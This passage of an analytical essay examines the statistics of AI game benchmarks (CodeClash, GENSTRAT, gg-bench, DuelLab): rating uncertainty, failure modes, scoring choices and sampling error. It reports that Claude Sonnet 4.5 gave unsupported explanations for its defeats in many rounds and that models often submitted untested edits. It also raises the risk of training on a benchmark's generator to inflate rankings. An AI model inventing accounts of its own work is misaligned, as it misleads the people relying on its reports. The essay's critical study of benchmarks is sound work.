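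With 28 pairs of models, 98% agreement means that about one pair switches order in every two resamples. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the close pairs, so an average over all pairs understates how uncertain the close ones are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 437 points ahead of Qwen3 Coder, too large a gap for luck to plausibly reverse. Its lead over GPT-5 is 29 points, and each of those two ratings has an uncertainty of 17 or 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first in 90% of the resamples by one method and 84% by the other.

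The resampling also keeps the pool of games fixed, so it estimates what would happen if the same models played the same six games again, not what would happen with six other games. If each resample also drew six games at random from the six, with repeats allowed, about a third of the resamples would leave out Core War, since (5/6)⁶ is about 0.33.

This second kind of uncertainty is much larger, as a comparison of the two leaders shows. Across the six arenas, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 ranges from 442 points in Claude's favour to 351 in GPT-5's, with an average of 32. If the six games were a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of that average (the typical distance between it and the average over the whole set) would be about 110 points. This calculation is only a rough guide because the developers chose the games by hand. GENSTRAT comes closer to a random sample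 because it draws its games from a generator.

Every resample also uses 15-round tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's win rate rose over those rounds while GPT-5's fell, so a shorter tournament would have suited GPT-5 better.

### Why programs lose

To find out what the models did wrong, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read records of the edit phases and answer fixed questions about them. Three of the researchers labelled 100 of the records, and their majority answer matched GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

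Most edits had no visible basis. An edit counted as grounded if something the model had seen, such as a log or a test result, gave a reason for it. Most edits by the two Claude models were grounded. For every other model, the edits were ungrounded in more than 65% of rounds, and for o3 in almost 80%. The logs contained hundreds of matches against the current opponent, but many models read only the first lines of one file or calculated the last round's win rate, neither of which shows why a program lost.

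Some models invented explanations for their defeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation of a defeat in over 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of rounds in BattleSnake. For instance, it might blame a collision after reading only the opening moves of the match. Where GPT-5 and the human labellers disagreed, GPT-5 was slightly more likely to report an invented explanation. That would make the published rates too high, although Yang and colleagues call them conservative.

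Models also submitted changes without checking that they helped, although the instructions suggested running the new program against the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in about 20%.

Access to the opponent's code didn't produce much better strategies either. In a separate experiment with three models, each received a copy of its opponent's program from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its share of rounds won fell by about 2 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in 13% of rounds, and its share rose by about 8 points.

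Yang and colleagues also conclude that models can't reconsider a failed strategy, because they rarely recover from a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss and less than 15% of those that followed five losses in a row. But a model that is unaffected by losing could have a similar record. If its chance of winning each round were 90% in three quarters of its tournaments and 10% in the rest, it would win 70% of its rounds overall. Three quarters of its losses would come from the tournaments in which it was the weaker side, so it would win only 30% of the rounds that followed a loss, and about 10% of those that followed five in a row. The reported results are thus about what one would expect if a defeat merely showed which model had the better program. They do show that an early advantage tends to last, but it is harder to say whether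 the losing model failed to learn, since its opponent was improving its program too.

### Strategy, code or tools?

Failed commands were not a large problem. The share of commands that failed ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 16% for Qwen3 Coder, and after a failure the next command worked more than 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues infer that the differences between models come from strategic reasoning and code quality rather than skill with the command line.

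This is plausible for the stronger models. A model that loses two or three of its 30 turns to mistyped commands still has plenty left, and the failure rates are too similar to explain gaps of hundreds of rating points. But a command can run without an error and still break the program. If a model deletes a function that the game needs, the command succeeds, but the model loses the round because its program is invalid.

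Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, found that such failures were common in a smaller relative of the model in last place. When Qwen3 Coder 30B played BattleSnake against itself in ten tournaments, only about 40% of its rounds ended with a valid program. It often made syntax errors and sometimes removed the starter code that a BattleSnake program needs to run. For a model like this, a low rating is weak evidence of poor strategy, because many of its programs never play.

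Zhang then tried to improve the model with further training. One version was trained on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5's play, rewritten so that each step included the observation, the goal and the action taken. In the rounds that Zhang counted as valid, this version beat the original model 9 to 3 with one tie, and beat Qwen3 Coder Plus, the larger model on the leaderboard, 12 to 0. Another version, trained mainly on examples in which the player checked its code after changing it, lost to the original 6 to 3 with three ties.

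This is weak support for the view that good decisions matter more than careful checking, because the results come from very few tournaments and small changes in the training reversed them. Versions trained on two or eight steps of context at a time each lost to the original model by 12 to 1, while those trained on four or six steps won. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still beat the best version in all 15 rounds.

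The labelled failures don't explain the ranking well either. o3 made the most ungrounded edits and was among the models that tested least, yet it finished third overall and first in Halite. Claude Sonnet 4 based most of its edits on evidence and finished 120 points below o3. One possible reason is that GPT-5, which judged the edits, saw each model's commands and their output but not its written reasoning, so a model that worked out a good strategy from the rules, without consulting the logs, would look as if it were guessing.

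Refitting the ratings using only rounds where both programs were valid would be a direct test. If the gaps barely changed, broken programs could not be the main cause. The test still wouldn't separate strategy from code quality, which Yang and colleagues mention together.

Codebases became steadily messier during a tournament, but a model with a messy codebase could still win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average and never reused 18 of them after the round in which it made them. In one tournament it wrote 13 files whose names began with "analyze_", most of which did the same job on different logs. GPT-5, in second place, created 21 files per tournament, while o3, in third, created fewer than 5. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between win rates and the number of files or lines that a model edited. A tournament ends after 15 rounds and only the playing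 program counts, so a high CodeClash rating is no evidence that a model writes code that other programmers could maintain for years.

### Against programs written by people

Relative ratings don't measure how good the programs are in absolute terms. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the RobotRumble arena, play ten tournaments against gigachad, the highest-ranked RobotRumble program with public code as of October 2025. Claude could revise its program after every round, while gigachad never changed. Claude lost all 150 rounds, and its programs won none of the 37,500 matches.

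This is a clear result for one model in one game. Yang and colleagues state it more broadly in their abstract, saying that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. gigachad's author was also not held to the limit of 30 turns per round.

CC:Ladder, a later addition to CodeClash, replaces the single expert with a series of human-written programs, 264 for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble. Yang and colleagues ranked them by having every program play every other. A model starts with the weakest program's code and plays seven rounds against each opponent in turn. To move up, it must win at least three of the seven, including the last. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it defeated in its best run. As in StarSkirmish, the opponents are fixed.

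CodeClash also used the ladder to check the harness. Three models climbed it with mini-SWE-agent and again with SWE-agent, which adds an editor, a file-tree view and a tool for searching code by its structure.

| Model | Core War, mini-SWE-agent | Core War, SWE-agent | RobotRumble, mini-SWE-agent | RobotRumble, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 205 | 43 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 233 | 54 | 54 |
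| GPT-5 mini | 260 | 262 | 57 | 57 |

These numbers probably count from the strongest program at rank 1, although Yang and colleagues treat a higher number as better. Their reading would mean that GPT-5 mini got past almost every human program and did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which contradicts both the arena ratings and their own statement that the ladder broadly agrees with the main ranking. Counting from the strongest program removes most of the conflict, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 then got furthest in both games and the order in Core War matches the arena ratings exactly. It also makes the models look far weaker, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have got past only the 60 weakest of the 264 Core War programs instead of about 200.

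The comparison of harnesses doesn't depend on the direction of the numbering. Four of the six scores are identical, and the other two differ by one and two places. The extra tools made almost no difference in these games, but the models rarely used them, probably because the codebases were small enough to search with Bash. A better search tool might matter more in a large software project.

The turn limit could also have a larger effect than the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically used 23 of its 30 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 stopped after about 15. A limit of 15 would therefore have cut about a third of Claude's turns and very few of the other two models' turns.

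### The leaderboard since 2025

In March 2026, CodeClash's website still ranked the same eight models. The ratings had shifted slightly, to 1385 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1366 for GPT-5 and 1343 for o3, which reduced the lead at the top from 29 points to 19. Newer models may well read logs and test their changes more carefully, but this leaderboard can't show whether they do.

By July 2026, CodeClash's code included three more arenas: Bomberland, which resembles the video game Bomberman; SCML, in which programs negotiate in a simulated supply chain; and CybORG, a simulation of cyber-defence. The last two are closer to practical work than a tank duel is. If the developers include all three in a new overall rating, the order at the top could change even with the same models. GPT-5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simple averages if it led by more than about 63 points on average in the new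 arenas. The two models are further apart than that in five of the first six arenas.

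## GENSTRAT: drawing the games from a generator

In CodeClash, removing one of the six games changed the leader. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate games instead of choosing them by hand. The program can create thousands of new card games, each with its own rules, and language models compete by playing them directly.

The first version of the study ranked nine models on 36,937 matches, and the revised version of November 2026 ranks twelve on 40,412. The revision also changes how the study describes games and models, and some of the first version's findings no longer hold.

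### One game and its filters

Every game has two players and is *zero-sum*, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. Each player holds cards that the other can't see. The generator starts from a whole number, the *seed*, which fixes all its random choices: the deck, the order of the phases (such as betting, auctions and simultaneous moves) and the conditions for moving from one phase to another. The software then writes a rulebook in English.

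Seed 4643 produces a game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. The players, Alice and Bob, have ten chips each. Each puts two chips into the pot and receives one card, and a round of betting follows, as in poker. Each player then secretly chooses Hold or Parry. If Alice holds and Bob parries, Alice pays three chips if Bob's card is higher, and otherwise Bob pays one. If both hold, Alice sees Bob's card and one chip changes hands. After a second round of betting, they choose between Press and Retreat, which can give Bob another card. If Alice has the king, they may also bid for a card from the deck. The best hand wins the pot.

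A human designer would probably have deleted the rule that each player draws a card between the betting rounds if the deck has at least two left, because the deal always leaves only one.

The generator allows a limited number of such dead ends. It tests each game in 2,000 matches between players who move at random, and rejects the game if the players average more than ten moves each or if too many phases or branches rarely occur. Only 2,000 of 12,351 games passed.

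Automatically written rulebooks can also be wrong. Shadarevian and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks in the benchmark left out or misstated a detail, for instance that an auction prize swaps a random card. They replayed 542 matches with corrected rulebooks and software, and the models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time. When given an identical prompt again, the models repeat their answer 88% to 97% of the time, so the errors probably had little effect.

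### Six measures of a game

The first version chose 50 varied games from the 2,000 by measuring each game on six axes in simulated matches. An *information state* is everything a player can see when making a decision.

| Axis | Formula | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| State space | log₁₀(number of different information states reached) | the game has many different situations |
| Temporal depth | Σ f × η² × r | early decisions affect the result |
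| Information sensitivity | share of decisions where the best action changes once the player's full information state is known | players must use their private information |
| Opponent modelling | Σ w × (1 − s) | the best action depends on the opponent's strategy |
| Risk | Σ w × (EV(best) − EV(safest)) / σ | playing safe costs a lot on average |
| Brittleness | log₁₀(Σ w × \|β\| / σ) | small mistakes are expensive |

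The sums run over the kinds of decision in a game or, for risk, over the game's information states. The weight w is each one's share of all decisions, and σ is the standard deviation of the final payoff.

For temporal depth, f is how many times a kind of decision comes up per match, η² is the share of the variance in payoff that the chosen action explains, and r is how many decisions the same player has left afterwards. A decision that comes up once per match, explains 10% of the variance and leaves the player two more decisions adds 1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the score. The median game scores about 0.11 in total.

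For opponent modelling, s is the largest share of simulated opponents against which a single action is best. EV is the average payoff of an action, and the safest action is the one with the highest tenth-percentile payoff. β measures how much the payoff changes when a player makes a few random mistakes at one kind of decision.

Most of these figures come from random play, so they are limited evidence about strong players. The best action against an opponent who bets at random may be a poor one against someone who bluffs sensibly.

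The selection method, *farthest-point sampling*, starts with the most central game and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. The 50 games therefore cover the extremes well, but unusual games are more common among them than in the pool of 2,000.

### The ranking

In the basic plan, two models play 40 matches of a game. The matches come in pairs with the same cards but the seats swapped, so a lucky deal helps both models equally. To save money, not every pair of models plays every game.

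The ratings come from the formula

y = α_A − α_B + ε

where y is the number of chips by which model A finishes ahead of model B, α is a model's strength and ε is chance. The ratings are in chips per game relative to the average model. A Bradley-Terry rating would count only who won, and in the first version it gave a noticeably different order, because some models win often but by little. The instructions told the models to maximize their chips, so the margin is the fairer measure here.

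The table shows the revised ratings, with results from two later sets of games.

| Model | 50 benchmark games | 10 fresh games | 10 games without betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.82 | +1.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.73 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.65 | +0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.52 | −0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.69 | +0.65 |
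| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.61 | −1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −1.76 | −1.18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not play the later sets, ranks seventh on the benchmark, just above Gemma. The top four models are within 0.09 chips of each other. No single game affects the ranking much. In the first version, removing one game left the whole order unchanged in 48 of 50 cases.

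### Equal strength, different profiles

A *capability profile* describes the kinds of game in which a model does better or worse than its overall rating. For each model m, Shadarevian and colleagues fit

α_m,g = β_m,0 + Σ β_m,a × z_a(g) + ε

where α_m,g is the model's strength in game g and z_a(g) is the game's position on axis a, in standard deviations from the average. Each slope β_m,a is the number of chips per game that the model gains, relative to the other models, when a game is one standard deviation higher on that axis.

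The first version reported clearly different profiles among the top three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained significantly on state space, opponent modelling and brittleness, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained significantly only on brittleness. Claude's estimated slopes on state space and opponent modelling (+0.18 and +0.13) were almost the same as Gemini's (+0.22 and +0.13), but Claude had played fewer than half as many matches, so its slopes were harder to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two profiles may therefore be largely due to the amount of data.

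The revised version uses five axes: state space, opponent dependence, temporal contingency, precision and information. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same rating, but GPT-5.4 gains 0.37 chips per standard deviation of temporal contingency and Gemini only 0.07. On state space, GPT-5.4 gains 0.06 and Gemini 0.28. GPT-5.4 would therefore be about 0.3 chips ahead in a game one standard deviation above average in temporal contingency and average on the other axes. Gemini would be about 0.2 chips ahead if the game were instead high only in state space. The estimates for Gemini are uncertain, however, because it played only 1,000 matches and had a single opponent in most games.

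The choice of axes also affects the results. In the first version, GPT-5.4 had a slope of only +0.06 on temporal depth, and its strongest axis was brittleness. Someone choosing a model for a task that needs forward planning would have reached different conclusions from the two versions.

A further test looked for patterns that several models share across the 50 games. The largest accounts for 38% of the variance and closely follows temporal contingency, with the stronger models pulling ahead when the best action depends on how the deal unfolds. The second accounts for 16%, no more than chance could produce, so the data support just one shared pattern. With only 50 games, the test could easily miss weaker ones.

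Some slopes also reflect how well models read long rulebooks. Rulebooks range from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and games with more states tend to have longer ones. Llama 3.3 70B loses 0.51 chips for each standard deviation increase in state space, but 0.20 after adjusting for rulebook length.

*Jaggedness* is how unpredictably a model's results jump between similar games. The first version compared each game with its three nearest neighbours on the axes:

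z_m(g) = (α_m,g − α_m) / σ_g

J_m = average over all games of the standard deviation of z_m among a game and its three neighbours

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the match results in game g, which puts games with high and low stakes on the same scale. Jaggedness was 0.092 for GPT-5.4, 0.086 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.062 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shadarevian and colleagues concluded that Gemini's results were the safest guide to how it would do in similar games.

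But with few matches per game, chance alone makes a model's results jump around, and GPT-5.4 and Claude had far fewer matches than Gemini. The revised measure fits a smooth surface to each model's results and subtracts the expected noise:

J_m = √max(0, Var(r) − mean(se²))

where r is the gap between the model's result in a game and the value predicted from the other 49 games, and se is the standard error of that result. The three models now score 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and the study says it can't resolve differences below about 0.1. The first version's contrast between them has therefore gone. Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.35, is still clearly the most jagged.

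### What random drawing adds

If a computer draws the games at random from a defined pool, a model's average score on them estimates its average over the whole pool, and the error of that estimate can be calculated. No one can calculate how much the result depends on people's taste when they choose the games by hand.

The first version's figures allow a rough calculation. Leaving out Llama, a model's strength varied from game to game with a variance of about 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 chips. With 50 randomly drawn games, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about

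0.5 × √2 / √50 = 0.10

With six games it would be 0.29. By this estimate, 50 games are too few to separate the top four models in the revised table, but GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.27 over the two Claude models is hard to explain by the choice of games.

GENSTRAT's published intervals don't include this error, because they come from resampling matches of the same 50 games, as in CodeClash. GENSTRAT also chose the games by farthest-point sampling rather than at random, so an average over them gives unusual games too much weight. A fair estimate for the pool would have to correct for that.

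In a separate, more direct test, Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the generator and fixed their predictions of each model's strength before any match. The predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is good evidence that the ranking holds for other games from the generator.

The main ranking doesn't show how models perform in games that the generator can't produce, such as those with three players or a shared goal, so the study tested other games separately. Results from ten card games without betting, made by a more general generator, had a correlation of 0.83 with the main ranking. The researchers also built six games outside the betting-game generator, including a board game with hidden pieces, a market and a contract negotiation. Results from individual games correlated with the main ranking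 at 0.66 to 0.88, and the average over all six correlated at 0.95.

Much of that agreement comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. The order among the strong models depends on the game. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but eighth of ten in a card game about secret objectives, while GPT-5.4 came first in one card game and fifth in the board game.

### Games invented by a language model

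*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes gg-bench, an earlier benchmark in which a language model invents the games. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and the code to run them. For each game, the researchers trained a program through a million steps of self-play and saved four versions along the way. The language models being tested then played against one of these versions.

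To ensure each opponent was beatable, the researchers played the four versions against each other, six matches per pair, and used the loser of the most one-sided pair as the opponent. They dropped any game in which no version won more than 80% of its matches against another. After this filter and checks for bugs and endless games, 126 games remained. Some may have passed by luck, because two equally good players would produce a 5–1 or 6–0 result about 22% of the time.

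In 2025, models without step-by-step reasoning won 7% to 10% of their matches, and reasoning models won 31% to 36%. These figures are now only of historical interest. They come from matches against fixed opponents, as in StarSkirmish, whereas GENSTRAT's ratings do not.

The two benchmarks differ most in what their pools represent. GENSTRAT's designers chose the probabilities its generator uses to draw games. The gg-bench pool starts from what o1 tends to write when asked for a game. Filtering then raised the share of number-choosing games from 20% to 37% and cut combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because combat rules are harder to implement. Results from a random sample of this pool would generalize only to games that o1 invents and that pass these filters, a category that is hard to relate to anything a user cares about.

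A language model may also reinvent an old game. In the gg-bench game Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They can't claim a square next to one already taken, and a player who can't move loses. Mathematicians know this game as Dawson's chess. On a line of 13, the player who goes first can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move. A model that knows this trick doesn't have to work out a strategy for an unfamiliar game.

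### When the family of games is known

Shadarevian and colleagues argue that GENSTRAT remains usable even after models train on the 50 games, because newly drawn games will still be uncontaminated. This is true of the particular games drawn.

But the family of games is known, so a company could train on similar ones, as it could with Gert Labs' rotating pool. It could use the generator to produce any number of them, and could even compute the best strategy for the small ones. Making the benchmark's games more complex wouldn't help much if the company could make its training games more complex too.

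The study also tested a related risk, that models win by recognizing poker. It measured how far each game is from Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small games common in research. If the models relied on poker knowledge, the usual ranking should have appeared most clearly in the games closest to poker. After adjustment for the five axes, distance made almost no difference. Without the adjustment, the strong models' lead was larger in games further from poker.

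That is reassuring about old knowledge of poker, but it can't rule out training on the generator itself. A model trained that way would do well on all the generator's games, however closely they resembled poker, including the ten fresh ones. It would do worse on games from outside the family. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, shows no sign of this so far. It came first in the games without betting and first or second in each of the six games built separately. But those six games are a useful check only as long as companies don't train on them too, so the researchers would need to keep building new ones.

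### Reasoning without code

Good play in an unfamiliar game requires a model to understand a long rulebook, keep track of who knows what and compare the likely results of its options. GENSTRAT is reasonable evidence for these abilities. But each player makes only about 2.4 decisions per match on average, so the ranking is weak evidence about planning over dozens of moves.

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games, and the strong models broke even against it. In these games, GPT-6 Astra chose an action that was optimal against equilibrium play 99% of the time, so a better model would have almost no room to improve on it. The harder games still distinguish between the strong models.

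Playing close to the equilibrium does not guarantee the most chips against weaker opponents. In one three-card game, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff sometimes with the jack against a player known to hold the queen. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed, but Llama 3.3 70B called every time, so each bluff lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra's rating in this game was −0.95, although its reasoning was correct against a good opponent.

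Another experiment separated knowing the opponent's strategy from working out a reply to it. The models played against programs with fixed strategies, and in some matches the prompt described the opponent's program. The description improved their results by about 0.72 chips per game. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible reply and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1.0 with the description and 0.7 to 0.8 without it, while Llama scored 0.53 either way. The strong models can therefore find the best reply to a strategy they know. Their lower score without the description is weaker evidence about their reasoning, because a player has little chance to learn how an opponent behaves in two or three decisions.

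GENSTRAT's ranking also matches the models' average strength in the six separately built games more closely than a popularity ranking does. Its correlation with that strength is 0.95, compared with 0.72 for the ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. These figures are imprecise because they cover only ten models, and popularity is a poor substitute for a test of reasoning, but they suggest that skill at such games is partly a distinct ability.

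GENSTRAT doesn't measure coding. In the ranked matches, the models never write a program, run a test or fix a bug, and a model that picks the right card may still be unable to write a function that picks it every time. Two of the ranked models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, wrote fixed-strategy programs for the experiment with programmed opponents, but those programs don't count towards the ratings. In a separate check on the rulebooks, a model rebuilt each of the 50 games as a program from the rules alone. Its versions disagreed with the original software 82 times, mostly because of errors in the model's code.

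## DuelLab: how many programs and matches a ranking needs

GENSTRAT's ranking depends on which games its generator happens to produce. When models write programs instead of choosing moves, a ranking also depends on which programs they happen to write, because a model asked twice for the same game may write a strong program and then a weak one. DuelLab, a one-shot coding benchmark, lists how many entries each model has and how far apart their scores are, which makes it useful for working out how many samples a ranking needs.

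### Rating one program

DuelLab compiles the source code that models submit and plays the programs against each other. Most of the games are abstract strategy games with no hidden information. According to DuelLab's *About this benchmark*, as it stood in May 2026, the games stay private during testing so that models can't rely on memorized strategies.

For each game, DuelLab calculates every program's Elo rating and subtracts an estimate of the rating's uncertainty. It converts the result to a score from 0 to 100, relative to the other programs in that game. The overall score is the average over all games in which the entry has played at least one match.

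Subtracting the uncertainty from the rating keeps a program that has won a few lucky matches away from the top, but it also makes rank depend on the number of matches played as well as on strength. Suppose program A has a rating of 1600 with an uncertainty of 60, and program B has a rating of 1580 with an uncertainty of 20. A gets 1540 and B gets 1560, so B ranks higher. More matches could reverse this order even if neither program changed.

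In March 2026, DuelLab added such matches in overnight runs. Its *Methodology* also labels each program as under-tested, provisional or stable, depending on how much it has played and how uncertain its rating is. Even a stable label applies only to the program that received it.

### When a crash doesn't count

DuelLab excludes faulty matches, such as those that end in a crash, from the ratings. The only exception is a match that reaches the move limit because both programs are stalling, which counts as a draw.

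Suppose a program wins 42 of its 100 matches, loses 18 and crashes in the other 40. Its win rate is 70% if the crashes are excluded and 42% if they count as losses. Excluding them would make it look better than a program that never crashes and wins 60 of its 100 matches.

Crashes also don't happen at random. A program might run out of memory only in long, complicated matches, which may be the ones it was most likely to lose. Excluding crashed matches would remove its hardest tests and take deserved wins away from its opponents.

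Excluding some faults is reasonable, because a program may exceed its time limit only because the testing machine was busy. If every crash counted as a loss, a weak model's rating would also reflect little except its crashes. But the remaining score measures only how well the programs play when they work. Producing a working program is a large part of coding, and CodeClash counts it, since an invalid program loses the round to a valid one.

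When stalls count as draws, a program that only moves its pieces safely back and forth gets half a win against a better program that can't break through. DuelLab acknowledges that bugs, misread rules and overcautious play can all produce such draws.

Averaging only over the games a model has played can inflate its score even more. Suppose one model scores 70 in each of four games and never produces a working program for two hard ones, so its average is 70. A second model scores 75 in each of the same four games and 45 in each of the hard ones. It averages 65 and ranks lower, even though it did better in every game.

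The second version of DuelLab, from July 2026, uses eight publicly named games and penalizes models for failed attempts. It multiplies a model's average by the fourth root of its success rate, the share of its attempts that produced a working program. This penalty is mild. Gemma 4 31B, at medium reasoning effort, succeeded in four of seven attempts, and its score fell from 32.6 to 28.3. Multiplying by the success rate itself would have reduced it to 18.6. For nearly all models in that version, more than 97% of the attempted matches counted towards the ratings, so programs that never got to play were a bigger problem than crashes during matches.

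### From 0 to 100 within one model

DuelLab's *Model leaderboard* of March 2026 covers 27 models. These are seven of them:

| Model | Entries | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 41.7 | 100 | 79.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 47.0 | 92.8 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 | 62.5 | 84.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 0 | 100 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 18 | 0.9 | 97.7 | 66.8 |
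| GPT-5 Nano | 22 | 0 | 92.2 | 38.0 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 4 | 6.9 | 46.0 | 25.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6's scores span the whole scale, but the lowest, a zero, may belong to a program that hasn't played yet, because DuelLab lists programs at zero until their first match. If so, and if the zero counts towards the average, excluding it would raise the average from 68.9 to 72.7.

DuelLab defines the range as running from a model's lowest overall score to its highest, and an overall score as an average over games. But many entries probably cover a single game, in which case the range does not compare repeated attempts at the same set of games. Six models have a highest score of exactly 100. If every entry were an average over the same games, all six would have had to place first in every game, which is impossible unless they tied. Single-game entries also make sense because a model writes each program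 for one game.

The range then mixes differences between games with differences between programs. Claude Opus 4.6 may have written an excellent program and a terrible one for the same game, or it may be reliably good at one game and reliably bad at another. If its programs for the same game vary that much, a user can't rely on any single one. If the variation is between games, a user who knows which kind of game their task resembles would have some idea of how well the model will do. Readers can't tell which is true unless DuelLab publishes the scores of several programs by the same model for the same game.

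Ranges also tend to widen as entries are added, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's narrow range across four entries doesn't show that it is more consistent than Claude Opus 4.6.

Still, the ranges allow a rough estimate of the error in the averages. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the range of 12 results is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, and the range of 15 about 3.5. That gives standard deviations of about 18 for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the entries are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 6 points. GPT-5.4's lead is 3.4 points, so the table can't show which model is better.

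### Three sources of error

Suppose a benchmark draws E games from a large pool, has a model write G programs for each game and plays M matches with each program. One match result can be written as

y = μ + a + b + c

where μ is the model's average strength over the whole pool. The term a is how much better or worse the model does in this game, b is how far this program differs from the model's average program for the game, and c is the luck of one match. Their standard deviations are s_game, s_program and s_match. Since scores are relative, s_game covers only variation in the model's strength compared with other models. A game that is equally hard for everyone adds nothing to it.

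Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. The benchmark has E values of a, EG values of b and EGM values of c, so the variance of the model's average is

s_game²/E + s_program²/(EG) + s_match²/(EGM)

and its square root is the standard error. The number of matches appears only in the last term.

For an invented example, let the standard deviations be 20 points between games, 25 between programs and 40 between matches. With six games, three programs per game and 100 matches per program, the variance is

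400/6 + 625/18 + 1600/1800 = 66.7 + 34.7 + 0.9 = 102.3

which gives a standard error of about 10.1 points. The next table changes the design in several ways.

| Games | Programs per game | Matches per program | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 30 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 18 | 1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 3 | 100 | 3.2 |

Ten times as many matches make no visible difference to the error. Ten times as many programs for the same games reduce it a little, but it can't fall below 8.2, the part that comes from having only six games. Ten times as many games, with three programs each, reduce the total error to 3.2.

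The fourth design has the same 18 programs and 1,800 matches as the first but spreads them over 18 games, which reduces the error from 10.1 to 7.6. For a fixed number of programs, one program per game gives the most precise average, but then nobody can tell whether a bad result came from the game or the program. A sensible compromise is to use many games and have more than one program for some of them.

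For a reader who cares only about these six games, the first term disappears and the error is about 6.0 points, nearly all of which comes from the programs.

### Why thousands of matches can mislead

Treating all 1,800 matches in the example as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, about an eighth of the correct figure. The matches aren't independent, because those with the same program share its bugs and those in the same game share how well that game suits the model. CodeClash's 25,200 rounds and GENSTRAT's 40,412 matches also look like very large samples if each one is counted as independent, but the rounds come from only six games and the matches from 50.

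Matches can even be exact copies of each other. DuelLab's *Invent, benchmark, and analyze game-playing intelligence* describes an engine that repeats a match move for move when given the same seed. If a game has a fixed starting position and no dice, and neither program makes random choices, only two different matches are possible, one with each program going first. A thousand matches would then be 500 copies of each, but a rating formula that assumed independent results would give almost no uncertainty. Random starting positions and a wider range of opponents would make the extra matches informative.

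### Comparing models on the same games

Readers usually want to know the difference between two models, and they can often estimate it more precisely than either model's average. In a *paired comparison*, both models play the same games, and the analysis uses the difference between them in each game. Here are invented scores for two models:

| Game | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
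| 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 6 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Average | 65 | 59 | 6 |

Each model's scores vary widely between games. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give the 6-point lead a standard error of about 11, so the lead would look like noise. The differences between the two models' scores in each game vary much less, and their average has a standard error of 1.7.

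Pairing helped because A and B do well in the same games. If ρ is the correlation between two models' strengths across games, the variance of their difference is

2 × [s_game²(1 − ρ)/E + s_program²/(EG) + s_match²/(EGM)]

With the earlier standard deviations and six games, the standard error of the difference is 14.3 when ρ is 0 and 11.7 when ρ is 0.5. Pairing doesn't shrink the program term, because each model still writes its own programs. Giving both models' programs the same opponents and starting positions can reduce the match term, but that term is already tiny.

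Looking at the differences game by game can also reveal when a lead depends on one result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from ordinary coding tasks, in which one setup led another by 0.054 on average and by 0.300 on a single task. The tasks were run only once, so the lead might have disappeared on a second run.

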